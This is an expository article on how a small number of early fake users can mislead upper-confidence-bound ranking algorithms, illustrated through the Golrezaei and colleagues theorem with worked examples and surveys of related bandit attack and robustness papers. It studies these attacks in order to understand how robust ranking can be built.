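# How fake users can mislead upper-confidence-bound algorithms that rank products online

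## How a store learns its product ranking from clicks

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose values are unknown at the start. An online store can use one to rank its products. The algorithm shows each visitor a list, records what the visitor clicks, and adjusts the list for the next visitor. UCB is a type of bandit algorithm, which learns each option's value only from the results of its own choices. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it.

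Fake users can mislead a store that learns its product ranking from clicks. These are visitors who have no intention of buying anything and are controlled by someone with an interest in the ranking. They click or withhold clicks to change it. If they come early, a small number of fake users can cause an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm to keep a good product out of sight long after they have left.

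The order of a list matters because shoppers read so little of it. In *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020) give the example of an Amazon search, which can return thousands of products, with a few dozen on each page. The shopper will probably never go past the first page, so the store wants to fill it with products people want. But a new product has no history, and the store can only find out whether people want it by showing it where they will see it, in a slot that another product could have had.

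A product's *click probability* is the chance that a real customer who examines it clicks on it. The store never observes this number, so it relies on the algorithm's record of examinations and clicks. The *feedback count* is the number of times the algorithm has recorded the product as examined, and the *empirical reward* is the share of those examinations that ended in a click. If 40 visitors have examined a kettle and 10 of them clicked, its feedback count is 40 and its empirical reward is 0.25, though its click probability may differ. The *horizon*, T, is the total number of visitors during the algorithm's run. *Regret* is the number of real clicks the store loses over that horizon compared with always showing the best ranking.

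### UCB on two products

Take the smallest possible case: two products and one visible slot. Every shopper looks at the product in the slot, clicks or doesn't, and leaves. Product one has a click probability of 0.6 and product two 0.3. (Real click probabilities are much lower, but these keep the arithmetic short.)

If a store tries each product once and from then on shows whichever has the higher empirical reward, it gets stuck on the worse product at least 12% of the time. With probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the first shopper passes over product one and the second clicks on product two. Product one's empirical reward is then zero, while product two's stays above zero however many shoppers ignore it. The store therefore shows the worse product to every later visitor and loses an average of 0.3 clicks each time. It could guard against this by showing a random product to a fixed share of visitors,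 but it would keep losing clicks on those random showings. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) points out that regret under that rule still grows in proportion to the number of visitors.

UCB gives each product a bonus that is large when the store has little data on it. For a product with empirical reward $r$ and feedback count $\eta$, the *index* is

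$$r + \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{\eta}}$$

with natural logarithms. This is the version Golrezaei and colleagues use; other papers put a different constant under the root, or the number of visitors so far in place of T. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, sets out the procedure in two steps: show each product once, then always show the one with the highest index.

Here is a possible run with T = 1,000, so log T is about 6.91. The indices are the ones the algorithm compares just before each visitor arrives.

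| Visitor | Index of product one | Index of product two | Product shown | Click? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | one | yes |
| 2 | 3.63 | – | two | no |
| 3 | 3.63 | 2.63 | one | no |
| 4 | 2.36 | 2.63 | two | no |
| 5 | 2.36 | 1.86 | one | yes |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.86 | one | yes |
| 7 | 2.06 | 1.86 | one | no |
| 8 | 1.78 | 1.86 | two | yes |
| 9 | 1.78 | 1.85 | two | no |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.56 | one | |

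When visitor 8 arrives, product one has three clicks from five examinations and product two has none from two. The algorithm still shows product two, because two examinations provide little evidence about it. The visitor clicks, and that is enough for the algorithm to show product two again. After nine visitors, it has shown product one five times and product two four times. It barely distinguishes between them yet, because the bonuses are still several times larger than the difference in click probability.

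The bonuses shrink, though. Suppose the empirical rewards have settled near the true values of 0.6 and 0.3. Product two's index drops below 0.6 once its bonus is under 0.3, which takes 77 showings. Product one's index is always above 0.6, so the store stops showing product two from then on. The store loses about 23 clicks over those 77 showings. With a horizon of a million visitors, it would show product two 154 times and lose about 46 clicks. A thousand times as many visitors only doubles the lost clicks because regret is of order log T.

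That calculation ignored random variation in clicks. An argument from Auer and colleagues accounts for it, and applies to the index above as follows. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two click probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws differs from its mean, implies that after any given number of examinations, a product's empirical reward exceeds its click probability by more than its bonus with probability at most $1/T^2$. The same bound holds for falling below the click probability by more than the bonus. Each product has at most $T$ possible feedback counts, so the chance that product one's empirical reward is ever too low by more than its bonus, or product two's ever too high by more than its bonus, is at most $2/T$.

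Leave that rare case aside. Product one's index is then never below its click probability, and product two's index is never more than two bonuses above its own. For the algorithm to show product two, two bonuses must therefore cover the gap:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{\eta}} \ge \Delta, \quad\text{so}\quad \eta \le \frac{4\log T}{\Delta^2}.$$

Each showing of the worse product loses $\Delta$ clicks on average, so the expected regret is at most $4\log T/\Delta$ plus a small constant. In the rare case, all T visitors may see the worse product, but this has probability $2/T$, so it adds only about two showings on average. Auer and colleagues use a slightly larger bonus and allow any number of options, and their bound has a leading term of $8\log T/\Delta$ for each worse option. Little improvement is possible, because Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no algorithm that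 does well on every such problem can have regret growing more slowly than log T.

Hoeffding's inequality applies here only if each recorded examination is an independent draw from the product's click probability, which requires the visitor to be a real customer.

### From one slot to a list

A store shows many products at once, and to learn about several of them from a single visit, it needs a model of how shoppers read a list. It could instead treat every possible list as a separate option, but ten products and four slots give 5,040 lists, and most of what the store learned about one list would not apply to the others.

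The most common account of how shoppers click is the *cascade model*, in which a shopper reads from the top and stops at the first product she clicks. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered a major search engine's rankings to see how clicks changed. They compared four hypotheses about *position bias*, the tendency to examine items near the top of a list and miss those lower down. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. Simple alternatives, such as attention that decays down the page, did not fit the data well.

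Under the cascade model, a click on the third product of five means that the shopper examined the first two and didn't want them, wanted the third, and never saw the last two. The algorithm adds one to the feedback counts of the top three products, credits a click to the third, and leaves the records for the last two unchanged.

Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2015), in *Cascading Bandits*, used this to extend UCB to lists. Their algorithm, CascadeUCB (CascadeUCB1 in the paper), keeps one index per product. It shows each visitor the K products with the highest indices, then updates every product down to the clicked one, or the whole list if there was no click. With a single slot, it is ordinary UCB. They proved that its regret is also of order log T. The bound has a term for each product outside the best K, which grows as the gap between that product and the Kth best narrows. In one simulation,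 the algorithm ranked 16 products for 100,000 visitors. The best products had a click probability of 0.2 and the rest 0.05. The algorithm lost about 1,290 clicks when the list had two slots and about 575 when it had eight.

Researchers still use this framework. Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025) call this form of feedback "now-standard" in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*. Kaluguri and Karamchandani (2026) build on the framework in *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations*, using UCB indices for problems where the feedback on each item is unreliable.

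In the pure cascade model, however, the order of the list doesn't affect the chance that a shopper clicks on something. She keeps reading until she finds a product she wants, so that chance depends only on which products are in the list. Kveton and colleagues tried putting the products with the *lowest* indices first, and in the eight-slot simulation the loss fell from about 575 clicks to about 181. They had no proof of why, but noted that this order brings in a lot of feedback on low-quality items, which could speed up learning. They also warned that it might annoy real users.

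Golrezaei and colleagues deal with this by letting shoppers give up. A shopper who doesn't click on the product in position $j$ leaves the store with an *exit probability* $q_j$, and otherwise goes on to the next position. Order now matters a good deal. Take three products with click probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and an exit probability of one half after each position. With the best product on top, a visitor clicks on something with probability

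$$0.3 + (0.7)(0.5)(0.2) + (0.7)(0.5)(0.8)(0.5)(0.1) = 0.384.$$

If the list is reversed, the figure is 0.244. If nobody left early, it would be 0.496 in either order. The best ranking in this model puts the products in decreasing order of click probability, and the store must find that order.

To update its feedback counts in this model, a store has to know where a shopper stopped reading, even when she clicked on nothing. Golrezaei and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a phone screen shows a few products at most and the shopper has to swipe to see more. The assumption is harder to justify for a desktop page that shows a grid of products, because a shopper may have rejected a product she didn't click on or never noticed it.

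*Multiple-Play Bandits in the Position-Based Model* (Lagrée, Vernade and Cappé, 2016) addresses this ambiguity with the *position-based model*, in which each slot has a fixed chance that the shopper examines it, whatever the other slots contain. The store sees only clicks, so it has to estimate how many times shoppers have examined a product. A hundred showings in a slot that half of all shoppers look at count as fifty examinations. The paper assumes that the store already knows these chances from past data, on the grounds that page layouts change much less often than the items in them. Its algorithm, PBM-UCB, then computes an index from the adjusted counts. *TopRank* (Lattimore, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) gives a theorem for a more general click model that includes the cascade and position-based models as special cases.

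### Fake users

Golrezaei and colleagues add fake users to the cascade model with exit probabilities. Each of the T rounds is one visit. Real customers behave as described above. Fake users appear in at most F rounds and can do anything that the store could observe a real customer doing. F is called the *fakeness budget*.

Formally, a single entity controls all of the fake users. Before each visit, it knows every list the store has shown and every action of every past visitor. It then decides whether the next visitor will be fake and, if so, which product the visitor clicks on, if any, and at which position the visitor leaves if there is no click. A fake user who clicks also leaves at that position, as a real customer would. The store sees only the click and the exit position, so it can't tell fake users from real customers. Even if it can estimate F from past data, it doesn't know which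 visits to throw out.

This definition is deliberately broad. It covers click farms, which firms hire to click on a product over and over, and also a competitor's agent who looks at the top product and leaves without clicking. Withholding a click uses one visit from the budget, the same as making one. A single visit can do both, since a fake click on the third product is also recorded as a rejection of the two above it. The definition also covers fake users with any goal, so an algorithm's guarantee against them must hold for the worst thing they could do with F visits.

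Regret therefore takes the worst case over everything the controlling entity might do. Let $X_t(\pi)$ be 1 if visitor $t$ is real and clicks on some product in ranking $\pi$, and 0 otherwise. With $\pi^*$ for the best ranking, $\pi_t$ for the one the algorithm shows to visitor $t$, and $P$ for the fake users' strategy, regret is

$$\sup_{P}\left\{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t(\pi_t)\right\}.$$

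This sum excludes fake clicks because, according to Golrezaei and colleagues, they bring the store no tangible benefit. Counting them could also make an algorithm look better when it is being misled. If a seller's fake users click on product two whenever it is on top, an algorithm that puts it there would be credited with a reward for each fake visit, even as those clicks distort its records. With fake clicks excluded, the harm shows up later, when real customers click less because the list they see is worse.

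Some earlier work on bandits counts the fake rewards when calculating regret. This choice makes little difference to the theorems because a fake visit contains at most one click, so the two versions of regret differ by at most F.

Much of the wider literature on manipulated feedback uses a *corruption level*, C, where Golrezaei and colleagues use the number of fake users, F. Ghaffari and colleagues, for instance, define C as a cap on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change an adversary makes to the feedback on any displayed product in each round. Like Golrezaei and colleagues, they measure regret by the clicks that would have occurred without interference. A fake visit can at most turn a click into a non-click or the reverse, so F fake users amount to a corruption level of at most F.

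## Proof that a few early fake users can mislead UCB

Without fake users, UCB's regret is of order log T. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that fake users can make it proportional to T, so the store keeps losing the same share of its clicks for as long as the algorithm runs. In their Theorem 1, they show that there is a case with two products in which $F = O(\log^2 T)$ fake users give UCB a regret of $\Omega(T)$. Here $O(\log^2 T)$ means at most a constant multiple of $(\log T)^2$, and $\Omega(T)$ means at least a constant multiple of T.

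In that case, product one has a click probability of 1, so every real customer who examines it clicks on it. Product two has a click probability of 1/2. The exit probability after the first position is 1, so nobody looks at the second. Ranking the two products then means choosing which one goes first, and the store learns only about that one. CascadeUCB and PBM-UCB, the list versions of the algorithm, make the same choices here as ordinary UCB, so the theorem applies to them too.

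### The two waves of fake users

Fake users make the first $4\log^2 T$ visits. In the first half of these visits, they look at whichever product is on top and leave without clicking. In the second half, they click on product two whenever it is on top and never click on product one. Every later visitor is a real customer.

If T is $e^{16}$, or about 8.9 million visitors, then log T is 16, and the index of a product with empirical reward $r$ and feedback count $\eta$ is $r + 4/\sqrt{\eta}$. Each wave lasts 512 visits, so there are 1,024 fake users in total, about one in every 8,700 visitors.

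In the first wave, neither product gets a click. Both empirical rewards are zero, so each product's index is just its bonus. The algorithm picks the product it has shown less often, so it alternates between the two. After 512 visits, it has shown each product 256 times, and each has an index of 4/16 = 0.25.

The second wave starts from this tie. Suppose the algorithm breaks it in favour of product two. The fake user clicks, and product two's index rises to 0.253. Each further click raises it again, because a click adds more to the average than the extra examination takes off the bonus. Product one's index stays at 0.25, so the algorithm doesn't show it again. (If the tie goes the other way, product one gets one more examination without a click, its index drops slightly, and product two takes over from the next visit.)

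This table shows the two records throughout the run. In the last two rows, product two's clicks and index are averages, since they depend on what real customers do.

| After visitor | Product one: examinations | Product one: clicks | Product one: index | Product two: examinations | Product two: clicks | Product two: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 0 | 0.25 | 256 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 0 | 0.25 | 768 | 512 | 0.81 |
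| 11,024 | 256 | 0 | 0.25 | 10,768 | 5,512 | 0.55 |
| 8.9 million | 256 | 0 | 0.25 | 8.9 million | 4.4 million | 0.50 |

From visitor 1,025 onward, the store shows every real customer product two. Only half of them click, whereas all of them would have clicked on product one, so the store loses about 4.4 million clicks, or more than 4,300 for each fake visit. Without fake users, the bound of $4\log T/\Delta$ from the previous section limits the loss to about 128 clicks.

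The number of fake users needed barely grows with the number of visitors. With $T = e^{20}$, or about 485 million visitors, the same strategy uses 1,600 fake users and makes the store lose about 243 million clicks.

### Why product one never comes back

Product one's index can change only when the algorithm shows product one. Until then it stays at 0.25, so the algorithm will show product one again only if product two's index falls to 0.25. Since the index is always larger than the empirical reward, product two's empirical reward would have to drop below 0.25. The rest of the proof bounds the probability of such a drop.

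Golrezaei and colleagues use a more cautious count than the one in the table. They rely only on the fact that the algorithm shows product two in at least half of the second wave. This holds because product one's empirical reward is zero and product two's is never lower, so UCB prefers product two whenever product two has been examined no more often than product one. When the last fake user leaves, product two therefore has at least 256 clicks, an empirical reward of at least 1/2 and an index above 1/2.

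The first 512 real customers can't undo this. Even if none of them clicked, product two would have 256 clicks from 1,024 examinations, a rate of exactly 0.25, and the bonus would still keep its index above product one's.

Now take any later moment, when $k \ge 512$ real customers have seen product two. Its record combines the fake period, with a click rate of at least 1/2, and the $k$ real customers. For the overall rate to be below 1/4, the rate among the real customers must be below 1/4 too. But each of them clicks independently with probability 1/2. Writing $X_i$ for 1 if the $i$th of them clicks and 0 otherwise, Hoeffding's inequality gives

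$$\mathbb{P}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}X_i \le \frac14\right) \le \exp\left(-2\cdot\frac{1}{4^2}\cdot k\right) = e^{-k/8} \le e^{-64} = \frac{1}{T^4}.$$

There are fewer than T such moments, so the chance that product one ever returns is at most $1/T^3$, or about 1 in $10^{21}$. Golrezaei and colleagues settle for a looser $1/T$, which is enough to give

$$\text{regret} \ge \frac12\left(1-\frac1T\right)\left(T - 4\log^2 T\right).$$

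The same steps work for any $T \ge e^{16}$. After $\log^2 T$ examinations without a click, product one's index is $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, which is at most 1/4 once $\log T$ reaches 16. Pulling product two down takes at least $2\log^2 T$ real customers, which is then at least $32\log T$, so Hoeffding's inequality again gives a probability of at most $1/T^4$. The argument also holds if the bonus uses the logarithm of the number of visitors so far instead of $\log T$. Product one's bonus then grows while customers don't see the product, but by visitor $T$ it reaches only the same $1/\sqrt{\log T}$.

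This full proof is in an appendix to the 2020 version of the paper. The main text has a shorter sketch, in which one step is wrong. According to the sketch, the clicks withheld in the first wave leave both products with empirical rewards below their true click probabilities, so product two's estimate can't fall once real customers arrive. This is true of product one, which has an empirical reward of 0 and a click probability of 1. But product two ends the second wave with an empirical reward of about 2/3, or at least 1/2 by the appendix's conservative count, and its click probability is 1/2. Its estimate then falls to about 0.51 after 10,000 real customers. The theorem still holds, because the proof in the appendix allows for this fall and requires only that the estimate stay well above 0.25.

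### Overestimates get corrected and underestimates don't

Golrezaei and colleagues explain why a seller can't keep product two on top just by hiring people to click on it. If the store overrates a product, it puts that product on top, where real customers examine it and their clicks (or lack of clicks) correct the estimate. But the store stops showing a product it underrates, so it gets no new evidence to correct that mistake.

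The damage differs accordingly. Suppose product two's record contains B clicks that real customers wouldn't have made. After $\eta$ examinations, these raise its empirical reward by at most $B/\eta$. As the store keeps showing product two, $\eta$ grows. Once $\eta$ reaches $3B/\Delta$, the fake clicks add at most a third of the gap between the two products. The number of extra showings is therefore roughly proportional to B and doesn't depend on how many visitors are still to come.

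Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, prove a general version of this. In their model, each option belongs to someone who can alter its feedback, up to a total budget of B, whenever the algorithm picks it. A restaurant might give some diners a free dish to get better ratings. Nobody can alter the feedback on the best option. Whatever the owners do, UCB's regret from each inferior option is then at most

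$$\max\left\{3B,\ \frac{81\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta}\right\} + 1 + 3\Delta,$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the rewards and can be set to 1/2 for clicks. For the two products here, with a budget of 1,024, this comes to about 3,075 lost clicks. (Their version of UCB has a bonus one and a half times as large.) The bound also holds if others can raise the best option's feedback but not lower it. Feng and colleagues contrast this with attacks that can alter any feedback, where a budget of order log T is enough to make regret proportional to T.

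*Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (2021) studies the same problem from the inferior option's side. If its owner can alter only its own rewards and has no information about the others, the owner needs a budget at least proportional to the number of showings to get more than about log T showings from UCB. So a seller who relies on self-promotion must keep manipulating rewards to stay visible, while one who can also suppress the better product needs to do so only once.

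UCB's bonus normally gives a good product another chance after a few unlucky visits. But the bonus depends only on the feedback count, and a fake visit adds as much to that count as a real one. After fake users have examined product one 256 times without clicking, the algorithm treats it as a thoroughly tested product with bad results.

The same kind of failure can happen without any fake users. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies bandit algorithms designed to minimize expected regret, including KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB. It shows that the chance of regret above $x$ shrinks only about as fast as $1/x$, up to values of $x$ proportional to $T$. An algorithm whose regret is usually small therefore has a chance of very roughly $1/T$ of regret proportional to $T$. When this happens, the most likely cause is that the best option did badly in its first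 few trials and the algorithm then seldom tried it again, while the averages for the inferior options were close to normal.

Their $1/x$ result depends on a technical condition that holds for essentially all continuous rewards, but clicks are yes-or-no outcomes, so the exact rate may differ for a store. In Theorem 1, every real customer clicks on product one, so this bad luck can't occur and only fake users can give the product a bad record.

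Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, had already described this weakness in a related algorithm, active arm elimination. It tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any option whose range of plausible values lies entirely below another's. An adversary can get it to drop the best option by altering the feedback in the first $O(\log T)$ rounds. UCB never formally drops an option, but in Theorem 1 it effectively drops product one. Their example is online advertising, where a bot can repeatedly run searches that bring up a competitor's ad and then not click on it, which lowers the ad's measured click rate and benefits rival ads.

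### Why the fake users must withhold clicks first

A fake user can refuse to click on product one only when the algorithm shows it. In the first wave, the algorithm shows product one every other visit because product two is getting no clicks either. If fake users clicked on product two from the start, the algorithm would hardly ever show product one, and fake users would have few chances to damage its record.

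Suppose all 1,024 fake users click on product two when it is on top and on nothing otherwise. Product two has an empirical reward of 1, so its index is always above 1. Product one gets no clicks, so its index is $\sqrt{\log T/\eta}$, which is above 1 only while its feedback count $\eta$ is below $\log T$. The algorithm therefore shows product one at most about $\log T$ times. With $\log T$ equal to 16, the algorithm shows product one 13 times. When the fake users leave, product one's index is 1.11 and product two's is 1.13.

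Then the real customers arrive, and half of them don't click on product two. After about 30 real customers, product two's index drops below product one's. The algorithm tries product one, the customer clicks, and product one's index goes up. From then on, product one's index stays above 1. The algorithm returns to product two now and then until product two's index has fallen to about 1, which takes around 290 real customers altogether. The store loses about 145 clicks.

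Reversing the two waves doesn't work either. If the fake users spend 512 visits clicking only on product two and the next 512 clicking on nothing, product one ends up with 40 examinations. Its index is 0.63, just below product two's 0.64, and it returns to the top after a few dozen real customers.

| What the 1,024 fake users do | Product one's examinations | Product one's index | Product two's index | Real clicks lost |
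|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on nothing, then only on product two | 256 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 4.4 million |
| Click only on product two throughout | 13 | 1.11 | 1.13 | about 145 |
| Click only on product two, then on nothing | 40 | 0.63 | 0.64 | about 20 |

(The last two rows follow the average course of events and ignore random variation in real clicks.)

In general, it takes $\log T/x^2$ examinations without a click to push product one's index down to $x$. The algorithm keeps showing product one during this time only if product two's index is about as low. So the fake users must also lower the index of product two, the product they want to promote, and half of the first wave is used for this.

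The second wave repairs product two's record. Without it, the outcome would depend on luck, because both products would have an index of 0.25 when the first real customer arrived. If the algorithm showed her product one, she would click, and it would stay on top. If it showed her product two and she happened to click, product two would probably stay on top. The second wave makes product two's lead too large for chance to reverse. This lead is larger than the fake users need, and a budget smaller than $\log^2 T$ can work. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives an attack whose total size is of order $\sqrt{\log T}$.

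### What such an extreme case establishes

Theorem 1 provides a counterexample, which is enough to rule out any guarantee that UCB's regret grows more slowly than T when the fake users have a budget of $4\log^2 T$. The theorem doesn't give the loss in a typical store or how often anyone could carry out the attack.

The 2023 journal version, in *Operations Research*, repeats the claim about existing algorithms almost word for word. According to its abstract, these algorithms "may converge to highly suboptimal rankings under manipulation", and "may" is the right word for a result of this kind. Golrezaei and colleagues did tone down a different claim. In 2020, they wrote that their own algorithms "significantly outperform" existing ones, but in 2023 they dropped "significantly".

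The proof doesn't depend on product one's click probability being 1, the most artificial-looking number in the example. No real customer ever sees product one, so its click probability affects only how many clicks the store loses. If that probability were 0.6, the same 1,024 fake users would still hide product one from every real customer, and the store would lose about 890,000 clicks.

When the fake users arrive matters much more. In the example, the first 1,024 visitors are all fake. The model allows this, but in a real store some genuine customers would probably arrive among them, and each one who saw product one would click on it. Product one's empirical reward would then settle near the share of real customers among the people who saw it. Fake users would have to make up more than half of those people to keep that reward permanently below product two's 1/2. If the click probabilities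 were 0.6 and 0.5 instead, they would have to make up more than a sixth.

Attacking an established product is also much harder than attacking a new product or a newly restarted algorithm. Suppose the store has already had 100,000 real customers, UCB has shown product one to nearly all of them, and everyone who was shown it clicked. To bring its empirical reward below 1/2, fake users would have to examine it about 100,000 times without clicking.

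In the example, customers also never see product one after it loses the top slot. On a list where customers look at several positions, a demoted product may still get some feedback from real customers, depending on how far it has dropped.

The result is most sensitive to product two's click probability. Product one stays hidden because its index of 0.25 is well below product two's click probability of 1/2, but few products in a real store get a click from half the people who look at them. If product two's click probability were 0.05, its index would fall to 0.25 after about 2,800 real customers, and the algorithm would try product one again with almost all of the 8.9 million visitors still to come. The theorem holds for any fixed click probability once T is large enough for $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ to fall below it, but for 0.05 that takes more than $e^{400}$ visitors, which no store will ever have.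 With 8.9 million visitors, the fake users would need a longer first wave. Pushing product one's index down to 0.025, half of product two's click probability, would take 25,600 examinations without a click, a hundred times as many as in the example.

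## How many fake users an attack needs

Golrezaei and colleagues use $4\log^2 T$ fake users in Theorem 1 because that number works for any fixed click probabilities once $T$ is large enough. For a store with a given number of visitors, the number needed depends mostly on how often real customers click on the product the fake users are promoting.

### A count for two products

The count below is a derivation from the UCB index, not a published theorem. Take the same two products and single visible slot as before, and let $\mu$ be product two's click probability. If product two's index never drops below $\mu$, product one stays hidden once fake users have pushed its index below $\mu$. By the formula from the previous section, this happens when the number of examinations without a click, $\eta$, satisfies

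$$\eta > \frac{\log T}{\mu^2}.$$

Product two also ends the first wave with about $\eta$ examinations and no clicks, so the second wave needs $\eta\mu/(1-\mu)$ fake clicks to bring its empirical reward back to $\mu$.

That is enough to keep product two's index above $\mu$ for the rest of the run. Let $m$ be the number of fake examinations in its record, and suppose $k$ real customers have seen it since. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of real clicks falls short of $k\mu$ by more than $\sqrt{k\log T}$ with probability at most $1/T^2$. A shortfall of that size lowers the empirical reward by $\sqrt{k\log T}/(m+k)$, which is less than the bonus of $\sqrt{\log T/(m+k)}$. There are at most $T$ values of $k$, so the probability that product one ever returns is at most $1/T$.

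With a million visitors, log T is about 13.8, and the count comes out as follows.

| Product two's click probability | Examinations of product one without a click | Fake visits in total | Share of all visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | about 170 | 0.02% |
| 0.15 | 614 | about 1,340 | 0.13% |
| 0.02 | 34,500 | about 70,000 | 7% |

For any fixed click probability $\mu$, the number of fake users needed grows only in proportion to $\log T$, so $\log^2 T$ is not the minimum. With a million visitors and $\mu = 0.5$, the strategy in Theorem 1 would use 763 fake users where 170 are enough. At $\mu = 0.15$, the same strategy would fail. Its fake users examine product one 191 times, which leaves product one's index at 0.27, and product two's index would soon fall below that.

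Suppression takes more fake users when click rates are low, because halving the click rate $\mu$ quadruples the number of examinations needed. At a click rate of 2%, fake users have to make up 7% of a million visitors. If the store expects only 100,000 visitors, the same calculation gives about 58,000 fake visits, more than half of the traffic.

The count also depends on the size of the bonus. Several papers discussed below use a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/\eta}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $\sigma$ is again the spread of the rewards, 1/2 for clicks. By the end of the run, this bonus is 1.5 times as large, so the fake users need 2.25 times as many examinations. A larger bonus would make suppression harder, but the store would then show its worse products more often even when nobody is attacking it.

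Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that even a cleverer attack needs at least order log T fake users to mislead UCB. Their attacker can change any reward that the algorithm observes, but must keep it between 0 and 1. UCB then tries every option at least $\log(t/2)$ times in the first $t$ rounds, whatever the rewards. This bound applies from about round 13,000 with two options and about round 650,000 with ten. It holds because one option's average can exceed another's by at most 1, and an option with fewer trials than the bound has a bonus too large for such a lead to overcome. An attacker who makes fewer than order log T changes can therefore corrupt only a small part of the evidence on the best option, and UCB's regret still grows more slowly than T.

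Since a fake visit changes at most one click, this limit also applies to fake users of a store with a single visible slot. Rangi and colleagues give a simple attack that reaches it. The attacker chooses a target option to promote and records a zero whenever the algorithm picks any other option. With $K$ options, the expected number of changes is of order $(K-1)\log T/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the target's average reward. This is the count derived above for suppressing one product, multiplied by the $K-1$ products the attacker must suppress.

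### Attackers who can rewrite real feedback

Some published attacks need much less manipulation, but fake users can't carry them out. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who intercepts the rewards sent to a bandit algorithm. Whenever the algorithm picks an option, the attacker sees the choice and the real reward, and can subtract any amount before the algorithm receives it. The attacker's goal is to make the algorithm pick a target option almost every time. The paper measures the manipulation by the total size of the changes.

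Against UCB, Alice leaves the target's rewards alone. Each time Bob picks another option, she subtracts just enough to bring its average below the target's by a margin $\Delta_0$, plus an allowance for random error. Bob then picks each of the other options at most

$$2+\frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta_0^2}$$

times. With a margin of about $\sigma$, the total cost is of order log T. If Alice knows T in advance, she can use a much larger margin, of about $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. Bob then gives up on each of the other options after a few tries, and her cost is of order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. In a simulation with two options and ten million rounds, Bob picked the worse option in all but two rounds. Without Alice, he picked it 156 times.

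Jun and colleagues also explain why Alice makes the other options look worse instead of making the target look better. To make the target look better than it is, she would have to add to its rewards in nearly every round, so the total amount she added would be proportional to T.

The final version of Zuo's paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), gives an attack that changes the rewards by a total of about $\sqrt{\log T}$, even if Alice doesn't know T. Her margin grows exponentially with the number of times Bob has picked an option, so he picks it only about $\tfrac12\log\log T$ times. In a simulation with a million rounds, a gap of 1 between two options and $\sigma = 1$, the changes totaled 15.9 on average, compared with 241.7 for the earlier attack.

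Zuo also proves a lower bound for two options with normally distributed rewards. If T is large and Alice spends less than

$$\Delta + 0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T} - 1,$$

then with probability 0.9 Bob picks the better option more than T/26 times. This grows at nearly the same rate as the cost of the attack, although the constants are far apart. In the simulated case, the bound is about 0.8. It has no practical use for clicks, because with $\sigma = 1/2$ and a million visitors it is at most 0.41, less than half of one altered click. The limit from Rangi and colleagues is the relevant one there.

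The simplest attack in Zuo's 2020 version, where Alice knows T, shows why fake users can't succeed with a total change to the rewards of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. Alice lets Bob try each option once and then pushes each rival's only recorded reward below the target's by a little more than $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, which is about 5.6 for clicks and a million visitors. But a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, so no visitor can produce a reward that low. Fake users have to add many zeros instead and wait for the bonus to shrink, which is why the attack needs on the order of $\log T/\mu^2$ of them. Jun and colleagues say in their conclusion that they assumed unbounded changes and that applications with bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis.

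Alice also changes the record of what real customers did. Jun and colleagues have in mind large systems in which one piece of software collects the rewards and another updates the algorithm, so Alice would need access to the data passing between them. Fake users can't delete real clicks. They can only add examinations of their own. Suppose 100 real customers have examined a product and 60 have clicked. Alice can lower its empirical reward from 0.6 to 0.1 by erasing 50 clicks, while fake users would have to examine the product 500 times without clicking.

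### Adding fake records

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) drops both of these assumptions. The attacker adds fake records to the algorithm's history but can't change real feedback. Each fake record consists of an option and a valid reward, such as a click or no click, and the algorithm handles it exactly like a real one. The main measure of the attacker's effort is the number of fake records.

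In one respect, this attacker is more powerful than the fake users in Theorem 1, because a fake record can be about any option, even one the algorithm isn't showing. The paper's example is a restaurant app, where a fake account can review any restaurant. Such an attacker could suppress product one directly, without first dragging down product two to keep product one on display. In the table above, only the second column would then count. The model fits reviews better than clicks on a ranked list, since a visitor normally has to see a product in the list before the store can record that she passed it over.

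The main tool in the paper is a suppression lemma, which gives the length of time for which a product stays out of sight. It applies to UCB with the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$, where $N$ is the product's feedback count. This bonus slowly grows while the algorithm isn't showing the product, so the product may eventually come back. Suppose its empirical reward is at least $3\sigma\delta_0$ below a cautious estimate of the target's click probability. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, UCB doesn't choose it again until about round

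$$\exp(N\delta_0^2).$$

This holds because, before that round, $\log t$ is less than $N\delta_0^2$, so the bonus is less than $3\sigma\delta_0$ and can't close the gap.

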